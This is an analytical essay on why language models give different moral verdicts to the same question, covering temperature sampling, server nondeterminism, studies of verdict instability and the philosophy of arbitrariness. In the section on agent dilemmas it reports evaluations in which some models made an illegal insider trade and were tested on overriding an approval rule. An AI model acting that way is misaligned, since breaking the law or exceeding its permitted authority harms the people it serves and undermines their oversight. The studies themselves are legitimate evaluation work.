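# Random variation in AI moral verdicts as arbitrariness or as a fair lottery

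## Why a language model can answer the same moral question differently

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate their answers partly at random, so the same model can give opposite answers to the same moral question. Suppose a landlord asks a model whether it is acceptable to evict a tenant who has paid her rent late four months in a row. The model answers "yes", but when he pastes the same question into a new conversation, it answers "no". If he acts on the answer he reads, whether the tenant keeps her home depends partly on which one he happened to get.

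One view holds that this variation is arbitrary and therefore unjust, since nothing about the tenant or her arrears explains why the model gave one answer rather than the other. The rival view, from the philosophy of lotteries, holds that chance can be a fair way to decide, as when a coin toss settles which of two equally needy people gets the only bed. Much of the dispute depends on the kind of chance involved, which in turn depends on how the models produce text.

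### From scores to a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Engineers call the drawing step sampling. The formula contains one adjustable setting, the temperature T:

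p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i (its "logit"), p_i is the probability of drawing that token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Lowering the temperature concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it spreads them out.

Suppose the landlord asks for a one-word answer and only "yes" and "no" have any real chance of coming up. At T = 1, the model gives "yes" a probability of 70 per cent and "no" 30 per cent, so the odds are 7 to 3. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominators and leaves odds of exp((z_yes − z_no) / T), so changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 49 to 9, which gives "yes" a probability of just under 85 per cent. Raising it to 2 takes their square root, about 1.53 to 1, which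 gives "yes" roughly 60 per cent. "Yes" is the more likely answer at every temperature, but "no" remains possible at any temperature above zero.

A system's verdict is the outcome it gives for a case, such as "acceptable", "at fault" or "give it to A". The verdict distribution is the set of probabilities with which one model, in one configuration, returns each possible verdict on one fixed input. In the example the distribution is 70/30, but the landlord sees only a sampled verdict, which is a single draw from it. He cannot tell from a "yes" whether its probability was 70 per cent or 99 per cent.

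A user has to ask the same question twice to notice the variation. Repeat agreement is the probability that two samples from the same model on the same input give the same verdict. If the model answers "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, two samples disagree with probability 2p(1−p), since either one could be the "yes". At 70/30, this is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so repeat agreement is 0.58.

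| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | Chance that two samples disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.48 |

When a model chooses between two verdicts, the chance that two samples disagree is highest when the verdicts are equally likely, at one half. That chance falls slowly as one verdict becomes more likely. Even when one verdict has a 95% probability, two samples disagree nearly one time in ten.

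Researchers can measure a model's verdict distribution by reading its next-token probabilities or by asking the same question repeatedly. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) uses both methods. Fifteen models each played a series of assigned characters while answering the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard instrument of moral psychology that asks for ratings from 0 to 5. The instructions told the model to begin with the rating, so where a company's interface discloses next-token probabilities, the researchers could read the distribution over the six ratings directly and recompute it for any temperature with the formula above. For the main comparison they used repeated sampling, which is cruder but works on every model. They asked each question ten times and measured the spread. As a check, they drew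 50 samples per question from some of the smaller models at three temperatures, and the results matched the computed curves well. Stability fell quickly as the temperature rose.

With ten samples, the standard error for a 70/30 split is about 14 percentage points, so it is hard to tell that split from 85/15.

### Models that reason first

Many current models write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer, sometimes thousands of tokens of it, and the software samples every one of those tokens too. The probability of a verdict is then a sum over all the reasoning texts that could have come first:

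P(yes) = Σ_r P(r) × P(yes | r)

where r stands for one complete reasoning text. The sum has far too many terms for anyone to compute, so repeated sampling is the only practical way to estimate it.

As an invented example, suppose that in 75 per cent of runs the reasoning focuses on the lease the tenant signed, and in the other 25 per cent on what eviction would do to her. The probability that it then ends in "yes" is 90 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, which gives the same verdict distribution as before. But in any single run, the token probabilities at the moment of the answer would be 90/10 or 10/90, never 70/30. The answer looks nearly settled by then because most of the random variation came several paragraphs earlier, when the reasoning turned to either the lease or the effects of eviction.

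Temperature also no longer has a simple effect on the verdict. For example, if a single early token determines the line of reasoning, halving the temperature moves that choice from 75/25 to 90/10 and the final word to nearly 99/1. The probability of "yes" is then about 89 per cent, whereas the one-word rule predicts just under 85. In a real reasoning text, hundreds of such choices interact, and no comparably simple calculation exists.

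At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. This does not always return the model's most probable verdict. For example, one opening might have a probability of 40 per cent and always lead to "yes", while two others have 30 per cent each and always lead to "no". Greedy decoding would take the first opening and answer "yes", although "no" would come up in 60 per cent of ordinary samples.

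### Why temperature zero is not a guarantee

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so it should give the landlord the same answer every time. But on the servers most people use, the text often varies between runs. Horace He traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost when the sum is rounded, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and rounding differences in them slightly change the scores it assigns to possible next tokens.

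The common explanation for why the order of the additions differs between requests, given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that the processor's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He quotes that explanation and thinks it mostly wrong, because when he ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data, the results were identical down to the last bit. In his account, servers process many users' requests together in batches, the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions, and that size varies with the traffic. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same complete set of requests would yield the same outputs, but no individual user can see or control the other requests. Even at temperature zero, the landlord's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service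 at that moment.

He measured the effect by sending one prompt, a request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open model from the Qwen family. He got 80 different texts, which all began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With modified software that keeps the order of the additions fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Operators can therefore get identical answers if they accept slower output. In a separate test, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 in the better of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) followed with a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and also attributes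 most of the problem to varying batch sizes.

Answers that differ in wording can still give the same verdict. Rounding noise is small, and at temperature zero it changes a token only where two candidates are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one run, while "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 in another. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise in token probabilities on four models and several kinds of processor. They found that it is about the same size for all probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly disappears close to 0 or 1. At temperature zero, a one-word verdict at 70/30 should therefore be stable in practice, because noise of a few points cannot close a gap of forty, but one at 50.1/49.9 could easily change. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation,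 likewise says that temperature zero removes most of the variation, leaving it on the few items where two options nearly tie, whereas ordinary sampling can change the answer wherever the model's probabilities fall short of certainty. At temperatures above zero, the noise also slightly shifts the odds of every draw.

This reassurance is weaker when a model reasons at length before answering, because a long text contains many near-ties between possible next tokens, and a different choice early on can change everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model varied across the combinations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. When they repeated the runs at higher numerical precision, the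 variation disappeared. The 9-point figure can't be applied to moral verdicts, but the mechanism behind it doesn't depend on the subject.

Users of some reasoning models cannot set the temperature to zero. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol as screeners of job applications. They found that both models accept only the default temperature when reasoning is switched on, and that under that setting identical CVs received different decisions on different runs. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who asked the earlier gpt-5-nano for a temperature of 0.1 got an error message that the model supports only the default value of 1.

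Other models accept a temperature setting but ignore it, which is easier to miss. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns its customers that Claude Sonnet 5 does this. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, R1, which says that setting the temperature "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect". The paper also reports a test in which R1 received the same problem twice with the temperature nominally at zero. R1 gave the same correct answer both times, but the derivations differed token by token and one was about 13 per cent longer than the other. A developer who sets the temperature to zero may therefore believe that a moral verdict is repeatable when the model is still sampling it as usual.

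### Three sources of variation

Two conflicting answers from "the same AI" can have three causes. The model may have randomly sampled a different answer to an identical input. The question may have been worded differently but meant the same thing. Or a differently trained model may have answered, for instance because the company updated its product between the two answers.

Psychologists have long distinguished variation that comes from repeating a test from variation that comes from rewording it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies their terms to language models. Test–retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same test is given again, and parallel-forms reliability is their consistency across versions that mean the same thing. Parallel-forms reliability can be very poor. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg, who reversed many of the models' apparent preferences in a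 set of moral dilemmas by changing the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Rewording of this kind changes the distribution of verdicts, and would do so even on a perfectly deterministic server, whereas repeated sampling draws from the same distribution. Someone who asks two differently worded questions once each and gets different answers cannot tell whether the wording or the sampling caused the difference. They would have to ask each version many times and compare the proportions of each answer.

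A third source of variation is training, because differently trained models assign different scores to the same words. Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but decide the same person's case differently. Legal and philosophical work on it developed around this third source, and its arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a single model that gives different answers to the same question.

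The subject here is the first source, a new sample from the same model on the same input. From the user's perspective, this includes the differences that server traffic causes at temperature zero, even though no random draw produces them. The input is everything the model receives. In a commercial chatbot, that may include hidden instructions, the date or notes on earlier conversations, so two chats that look identical on the screen do not always have the same input.

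The effect of a sampled verdict on people also depends on whether it is used for allocation or assessment. Allocation is deciding who gets a good when there isn't enough for everyone with a claim to it. Assessment is deciding what is true of one case, or what is owed to it, on its own merits. The landlord asked for an assessment. He would have been asking for an allocation if he had asked which of three equally deserving applicants should get his one empty flat.

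## How often verdicts change when nothing in the case has changed

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer et al., 2023), an early study, presented 28 language models with moral scenarios of high and low ambiguity and measured, among other things, how consistently each model chose. Later studies have put identical questions to newer models repeatedly, and mostly find that a model gives consistent verdicts on the great majority of cases. On the rest, the amount of variation depends on the case, the temperature and what is done with the answer.

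### Everyday quarrels, judged more than once

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Four models had to choose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. Each model judged every unaltered post three times at a temperature of 0.4. It also judged 200 randomly chosen posts 15 times each, and from these 15 answers the researchers calculated the normalised entropy, a measure of how widely the verdicts spread:

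NE = −(1 / log K) Σ_k p_k log p_k

K is the number of possible verdicts, here five, and p_k is the share of the 15 answers that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over all five verdicts. If the answers are split between only two verdicts, the result stays well below 1. One dissenting answer in 15 gives 0.15, a 70/30 split gives 0.38, and an even split gives 0.43.

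| Model | Mean normalised entropy | Three runs not unanimous | Two runs disagree (approx.) | Verdict flips after trivial edits | Verdict flips after a changed point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

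Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report self-disagreement of 4 to 13 per cent, which is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous. Unanimity across three runs is a stricter test than repeat agreement, which compares only two. When one run of three dissents, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the chance that any two runs disagree is about two thirds of the reported figure. Repeat agreement is therefore about 97 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 91 per cent for DeepSeek V3. Two different models agreed on the same post only 71 per cent of the time on average, so a user who wants a different verdict is much more likely to get one by switching models than by asking the same model again.

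A temperature of 0.4 keeps these numbers low. The instructions asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the temperature formula for one-word answers should roughly apply. That formula turns a 95/5 split at 0.4 into about 76/24 at a temperature of 1, and raises the chance that two samples disagree from just under 10 per cent to 36 per cent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that other settings could change the stability they measured, and their figures are not a reliable guide to what users see at ordinary settings.

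Some changes of verdict hardly matter to the narrator, such as a change from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is". Of the 78 changes the researchers classified in the repeated samples, 43 left the narrator's position the same. In the other 35, the narrator went from cleared to blamed 15 times and from blamed to cleared 20 times, so there is no clear sign that the random variation makes either outcome more likely.

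Verdicts are least stable in ambiguous cases. In one post, a man is making tea when his girlfriend, who gets debilitating anxiety from caffeine, asks for an Earl Grey. He gently tries to change her mind, and she feels judged. Three of the models found no one at fault and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. Verdicts on posts like this one, where nobody has clearly broken a norm, also changed most easily when the researchers had the text rewritten.

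To test the connection, they calculated each post's entropy from 14 of its 15 runs and compared it with how often the verdicts on rewritten versions of the post differed from the verdict in the remaining run. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. In their fitted curves, the chance of a different verdict was 15 to 25 per cent for posts with an entropy of about 0.05, and 35 to 55 per cent for posts at 0.4.

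Part of that connection is automatic. An entropy of 0.4 is close to a coin toss between two verdicts, so two samples of the untouched text would disagree about 45 per cent of the time, and the rewriting may have had no effect. At an entropy of 0.05, they would disagree only about 3 per cent of the time, so most of the flips there must come from the rewriting.

### Noise compared with rewording

The trivial edits in the table dropped a background sentence, changed an irrelevant detail or added a remark about something like the weather. They flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts on average, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard as largely within the noise. That comparison understates the effect of the edits a little. A flip means that one new answer differs from the majority verdict of three earlier runs, whereas the noise figure counts any disagreement among the three. If only chance were at work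 and only two verdicts were possible, the flip rate would be between one third and two thirds of the noise figure. The average noise figure is 8.3 per cent, so rerunning the unedited cases should flip roughly 3 to 5.5 per cent of verdicts, and the trivial edits probably cause some of the remaining flips.

Changing the point of view clearly affected the verdicts. When the researchers had the same quarrel retold in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang, 24.3 per cent of verdicts changed, several times what resampling could produce.

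The most alarming figures also usually come from studies that changed the question. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested three fairly small open models and found contradictions in up to 78 per cent of comparisons between answers about the same scenario. But it varied the question's framing each time, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model contradicts itself on an identical input.

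### Dilemmas in which the model has to act

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine newer models a job and a decision to make on the spot, rather than asking for their opinion on a forum post. In the first scenario, an environmental-monitoring agent detects a chemical leak, and an engineer asks it to intervene although its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In the second, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because they can't afford it. In the third, an agent at a financial service can either answer a customer's question about data policies directly or send a link to the privacy policy, which is the preferred option in its instructions.

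The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of seriousness, and ran every combination 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. They then calculated a score called decisiveness:

D = 1 − 4 × (1/J) Σ_j p̄_j (1 − p̄_j)

J is the number of levels, here five, and p̄_j is the share of runs at level j in which the model took the action. D is 1 if the model does the same thing in every run at each level, and 0 if it acts in exactly half of the runs at each level. Because the formula scores each level separately, a model isn't penalized for acting when the stakes are low and holding back when they are high. D converts easily to repeat agreement, since it equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs at the same level disagree. For example, a 70/30 split gives a D of 0.16.

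On the question about data policies, six of the nine models scored below 0.20, meaning that their decisions typically split more evenly than 72/28. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, disclosed the information in almost every run. Kimi K2.6 withheld it in 85 to 90 per cent of runs, so two of its runs would disagree about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

The consistency of verdicts depended as much on the scenario as on the model. Llama 3.3 had a decisiveness of 0.15 in the data policies scenario. In the chemical spill scenario, its overall score, which combines decisiveness with three other measures, was 1.00, which it could reach only by giving nearly the same verdict in every run.

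A model can have low decisiveness without choosing at random, because p̄_j pools five paraphrases. A model that always acted on two of them and never on the other three would have a p̄_j of 0.4 and a decisiveness of 0.04. Llama's scores can be used to separate the effect of wording from that of sampling. Its decisiveness of 0.15 corresponds to an average total variance of (1 − 0.15)/4, or about 0.21. Libert and colleagues also report a stability score, which measures only the differences between paraphrases, and Llama's score of 0.59 implies that these account for about 0.04 of the 0.21, or roughly a fifth. The remaining 0.17 comes from sampling differences between runs on the same text, so two such runs would disagree about 34 per cent of the time.

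The researchers also wrote versions in which further information settled the matter, such as the customer citing the law that authorises disclosure. In these versions of the data-policy scenario, GPT-5.4 chose the right option essentially every time, even though it had scored low on decisiveness when the question was open. Its choices were random only when there was no obvious answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right option in only about 72 per cent of runs, because it reliably repeated one mistake, disclosing details even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors.

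### Temperature, and noise that is only counting error

In an appendix, Libert and colleagues measured how temperature affects such decisions. They used an existing scenario in which a model acting as a trader can use an illegal insider tip, and ran seven models 300 times each at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B practically never made the trade at any temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 made it in 59 to 76 per cent of runs, somewhat less often as the temperature rose. DeepSeek V3.1 made it in 5.3 per cent of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3 per cent at 0.6, but less often at higher temperatures.

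Under the formula for one-word answers, an unlikely answer never becomes rarer as the temperature rises, so the formula can't produce a curve like DeepSeek's, which rises and then falls. That shape would make more sense if the temperature had changed the text DeepSeek wrote before deciding. Whatever the mechanism, a developer who adjusts the temperature to make the prose livelier may also change how often the system breaks the law.

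In the same appendix, Libert and colleagues report repeating a block of 300 runs six times at a fixed temperature. The rate of illegal trades varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between blocks, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. They take this as evidence against the common assumption that temperature zero makes evaluations reproducible, but any count of random events varies from block to block. If a model makes the trade with probability one half, the standard error of a rate based on 300 runs is √(0.25/300), or about 2.9 points, and the highest of six such rates will on average exceed the lowest by about 7 points. The paper does not specify whether "3–10 points" is the gap between the highest and lowest rates. If it is, independent draws from one unchanging verdict distribution account for nearly all of it, and nothing suggests that the distribution changed between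 blocks.

The appendix does support the narrower point that DeepSeek's decisions varied even at temperature zero. It made the illegal trade in 5.3 per cent of runs at that setting, whereas a perfectly repeatable system would have made it in all of them or none.

### What a cut-off does to small differences

Ul Haq and colleagues, mentioned earlier, tested AI models as screeners of job applications. Screening involves decisions about people, not moral verdicts in the narrow sense, but their data show how often random variation in scores changes a decision that depends on a cutoff. Each model scored 572 CVs from 0 to 100 against a job description in the same occupation, seven times each, with nothing changed between runs. A score of 50 or more counted as "fit". For GPT-6 Luna, 5.6 per cent of the labels differed from that CV's most common label. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 1.7 per cent.

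For each of the 11 jobs, the researchers also made a reference shortlist of the five applicants with the highest average scores, then measured what share of them missed the top five in any one run. The share was 29.6 per cent with GPT-6 Luna, or about three people for every two shortlists, and 18.3 per cent with GPT-6.1 Sol, or nearly one person per shortlist.

The same small variation in scores produced both sets of numbers. GPT-6 Luna's scores for a given CV had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Suppose two applicants average 80 and 78 over many runs and only one place is left. Both are so far above 50 that neither will be labelled unfit. But the difference between their scores in a single run has a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, so if the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, the weaker applicant scores higher about 37 per cent of the time. With GPT-6.1 Sol, whose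 scores vary by about 1.4 points, the figure is still 16 per cent.

A fixed threshold for the "fit" label matters only to applicants who score near it, and most of the 572 didn't. The cutoff for a shortlist depends on the fifth-best applicant's score, where strong candidates' scores are close together and also vary. Ties make the shortlist even less stable, since the models answered the scoring questions in whole steps and several applicants could get the same total. A model can therefore seem dependable when assessing fit and much less so when allocating places on a shortlist, without any change in how it scores.

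Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Only 2.9 per cent of its reference candidates missed the shortlist in a given run. On a separate set of CVs labelled as good or bad matches, JEV told the two apart about as well as the noisier GPT models. Another decision model, Laya, gave identical results in every run but was barely better than chance at recognising a suitable applicant.

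### Telling noise from bias

Random variation also makes discrimination harder to detect. Ul Haq and colleagues took candidates GPT-6 Luna had shortlisted and added a name or a line about gender, ethnicity or origin to their CVs. Between 24.5 and 50 per cent then dropped out of the top five, depending on what was added. But 29.6 per cent also dropped out when the researchers reran the CVs unchanged. An auditor who ran each CV once could mistake chance for prejudice, or miss real prejudice because random variation obscured it.

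In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) designed an audit to measure the two separately. He took 1,000 of American consumers' complaints about financial companies and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles. The styles were meant to suggest writers of different age, education, social status and place of residence while preserving every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and JEV then decided whether the complainant should get no remedy, a correction without payment, or money.

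Writing styles associated with older, better-educated and higher-status people did slightly better on average, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint, however, got different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time, depending on the system. Bias between groups can be smaller than the instability of individual decisions because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in group averages. If three complainants in a hundred would get money only when they write formally, and three others only when they write plainly, the gap between the styles is zero, but six people's results still depend on how they write.

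The 2.6 to 6.3 per cent comes from restyled texts, so it mixes the effects of wording and chance. To measure chance alone, Priest also ran identical texts twice. JEV's preferred remedy changed in 2.5 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, run at temperature zero, changed its decision in 2.8 per cent. These figures count changes among all three remedies, while the restyled-text figures concern only money, so subtracting one from the other would not isolate the effect of wording.

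For JEV, Priest also divided up the variation in the probability of a monetary award between versions of the same complaint. The persona each style was meant to suggest accounted for about 1.6 per cent of it, counting only effects that held across both rewriting models. The order of the answer options and random variation between reruns accounted for 12 per cent. Most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting and how it happened to phrase each version. Some rewrites may have accidentally altered a fact, but when Priest excluded those flagged by either of two independent AI auditors, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate in the audited sample was still 94 per cent of its previous level.

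Reducing bias does not necessarily make verdicts more stable. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in one standard style before GPT-4o-mini decided it, the gaps by education and social status shrank by about 90 per cent, but he found no clear reduction in how much decisions varied between versions of the same complaint.

A disagreement rate of a few per cent can also understate the stakes for the people who win. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in only 8.6 per cent of its decisions, and it decided differently on two versions of the same complaint 3.8 per cent of the time. In half of those mismatches, or 1.9 per cent of all pairs, the first version got the money and the second did not. So 22 per cent of awards (1.9 divided by 8.6) would have disappeared if the system had read another version of the same complaint.

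The instability was also concentrated in a minority of complaints. If every complaint had carried the same small risk of an odd decision, a disagreement rate of 3.8 per cent would have left about half of them with at least one odd decision among the 36 versions, but only 14.6 per cent had one. The other 85 per cent got the same answer about money all 36 times, so the dispute over arbitrariness and lotteries hardly applies to them. Among the complaints with at least one odd decision, two versions disagreed about a quarter of the time, roughly as often as two random draws from an 85/15 split would.

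## What it means to call a decision arbitrary, and whether arbitrariness wrongs anyone

If a tenant lost her home because a chatbot happened to answer "yes", most people would call the decision arbitrary. The word has several meanings, though, and a decision can be arbitrary in some of these senses without giving anyone a right to complain. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) distinguish these meanings for automated decisions about jobs and loans. They conclude that an isolated arbitrary decision does not, as such, wrong the person it goes against, though they admit this may seem counterintuitive.

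### Four things the word can mean

A decision may be arbitrary because nobody could have predicted it. A verdict sampled at 70/30 fits this description, since neither the landlord nor the company that runs the model can know which answer will come up. But predictability is a matter of degree, and at 99/1 a model's answer is probably easier to predict than most human advice.

"Arbitrary" can also mean that no rule constrains the decision. Creel and Hellman think this sense rarely applies to an algorithm, which is by definition a set of rules. Sampling also follows a rule, since the formula gives "yes" a probability of 70 per cent and the software draws accordingly. But this rule constrains only the odds, so either verdict remains possible.

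They consider two stricter versions of this second meaning, which require that people be able to understand the rule or reproduce the result. An ordinary algorithm can fail the first requirement by being too complicated to follow, though a full explanation of its result still exists. A sampled verdict fails it differently, because part of its explanation is a random number or the traffic on the server, and understanding the model better would not make that a fact about the tenant. On the second requirement, they write that an algorithm will "produce the same result when run on the same inputs", which is true of most of the screening tools they discuss but not of a language model that samples.

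A third meaning is that the decider had no reason at all. The landlord may get a "yes" with one reason, such as the lease, or a "no" with another, such as the harm of eviction, but neither answer comes with a reason why he got it rather than the other. This gap can be hard to see when a model reasons first, because the verdict follows from the argument on the screen and the reader doesn't see that the software sampled the argument too. Creel and Hellman reply that a decider can have a good reason for using a random procedure, such as a lender's belief that a lottery is the fairest way to allocate loans. Companies presumably have reasons for sampling, such as more varied text, but those reasons don't concern fairness to tenants.

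Finally, a decision can be arbitrary because the method behind it serves the decider's own aims badly. Creel and Hellman think this is closest to what rejected applicants usually mean when they call a decision arbitrary. To support the claim, an applicant would have to show that another method, using the evidence the decider had, would have done better across all cases. A single mistake isn't enough, since every method makes some.

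A single sampled verdict often fails that test, assuming that the landlord wants the right answer and that there is one. Suppose that when the model splits 70/30, the likelier verdict is right 70 per cent of the time. A single sample is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the majority of three samples is right about 61 per cent of the time. By asking often enough, the landlord could identify the likelier verdict and raise this to 70 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumption, but the likelier verdict is more likely to be right than a single sample whenever it is right more than half the time. Asking again takes almost no effort, so relying on one answer before an eviction is a poor way for the landlord to pursue his own aim.

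### Why an isolated arbitrary decision may wrong no one

Creel and Hellman argue by elimination. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. People have an interest in predictable decisions, but no general right to them. Where such a right exists, it comes from something more specific, such as a promise.
2. Algorithms follow rules, so a lack of rules is not what is wrong with their decisions. People who demand rules they can understand want them for other purposes.
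3. What remains is a demand for reasons, and those reasons must serve the public, the person refused or the decider.
4. A decider who must serve the public or the person refused has a separate duty to do so. Breaching that duty is what wrongs people, and arbitrariness drops out.
5. Nobody owes it to other people to pursue his own aims efficiently.
6. So an arbitrary decision does not wrong the person refused merely because it is arbitrary.

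American law requires lenders to explain why they refuse a loan. Creel and Hellman think the requirement serves to expose discrimination, show applicants how to qualify next time, and let them correct errors such as a false record of bankruptcy. On their account, the requirement doesn't show that applicants have a right to comprehensible rules.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces harms his own business, but that gives an applicant with brown laces no claim against him. Efficient decisions can also wrong people. An employer who uses race as a proxy for some trait he cares about may serve his own aims well, but he still wrongs the applicant he rejects. Creel and Hellman do allow that a ban on irrational decisions might help expose decisions made for bad reasons.

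They make exceptions for promises, reliance and other rights. They think an employer who advertises certain qualifications and then ignores them may wrong applicants who spent time applying because of the advertisement, but they are unsure even about this. If an employer interviews three candidates with all the advertised qualifications, realises that she misunderstood what the job requires, and hires someone else, they don't think she has wronged the three. In criminal justice, by contrast, the stakes create a duty to be accurate, and arbitrariness matters for that reason. The argument is limited to fields without set criteria, such as private hiring and lending. They take a different view when many institutions rely on the same algorithm, and recommend randomisation as a remedy.

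The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. A bank with a duty to serve the public can breach it without being arbitrary, for example through careful, well-reasoned greed, but some duties are duties to decide for certain reasons. An examiner has to grade an essay on its quality, and if she tosses a coin instead, she breaches her duty because she has no reason of that kind. Creel and Hellman could count the examiner's case among their exceptions, but the arbitrariness of her decision would still be what breaches the duty.

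The example suggests that it is more useful to call a decision arbitrary when it lacks the kind of reason it calls for. A grade decided by coin toss is arbitrary because grading calls for a reason, but a raffle result is not, because a raffle calls for no reason to prefer one ticket over another. If Creel and Hellman are right, private hiring is closer to the raffle than most applicants assume.

### When someone asks for moral advice

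The landlord's question is closer to the essay case. He asked for a judgment on the reasons for and against eviction, and an adviser who takes on that question isn't pursuing its own aims. An accountant who fills in a client's tax return with random figures can't defend herself by saying that people don't have to pursue their own aims efficiently, because the aim was the client's.

For a language model, any such duty falls on the company that offers it as an adviser. How much the company owes depends on what it led the user to expect. A company that warns users that the model's answers vary has promised less than one that presents each answer as a considered view. Creel and Hellman could accept all of this, since their exceptions include promises and reliance, but these are normal in advice, not exceptional as they are in private hiring.

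The tenant, by contrast, asked for nothing and may not know that the landlord consulted a model. If evicting her would be wrong, it wrongs her whether the probability of a "yes" was 30 or 100 per cent. The landlord could have gone ahead without asking if evicting her is acceptable. Either way, the randomness seems to add nothing to her complaint, as Creel and Hellman would expect.

They also say, though, that a decider should take other people's interests into account. A landlord who acts on one sampled answer leaves that task to the model, and chance may determine how well it is done. In the earlier example, only a quarter of the runs focused on what eviction would do to the tenant. If the landlord had tossed a coin, he would at least have known that he hadn't considered her interests, whereas the model's answer may look like a full consideration of the case even when it leaves her out.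 Even if the verdict was correct, she could object that he was careless. He could have avoided that objection by reading several answers and thinking about what each raised.

### Like cases and unlike verdicts

Comparison with other people raises a further complaint. Suppose two landlords whose tenants are in exactly the same position send the model the same text. One gets "yes" and evicts the tenant, while the other gets "no" and doesn't.

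Lawyers have traditionally objected to such differences. *Foolish Consistency* (Peters, 1996), a critical study of why courts follow precedent, cites two American judges. Benjamin Cardozo endorsed the view that deciding alternate cases on opposite principles would be a gross injustice. William O. Douglas wrote that there is no equal justice if a negligence rule applies in the morning but not in the afternoon. Douglas's example applies almost literally to an AI model whose answers can depend on how busy its server is.

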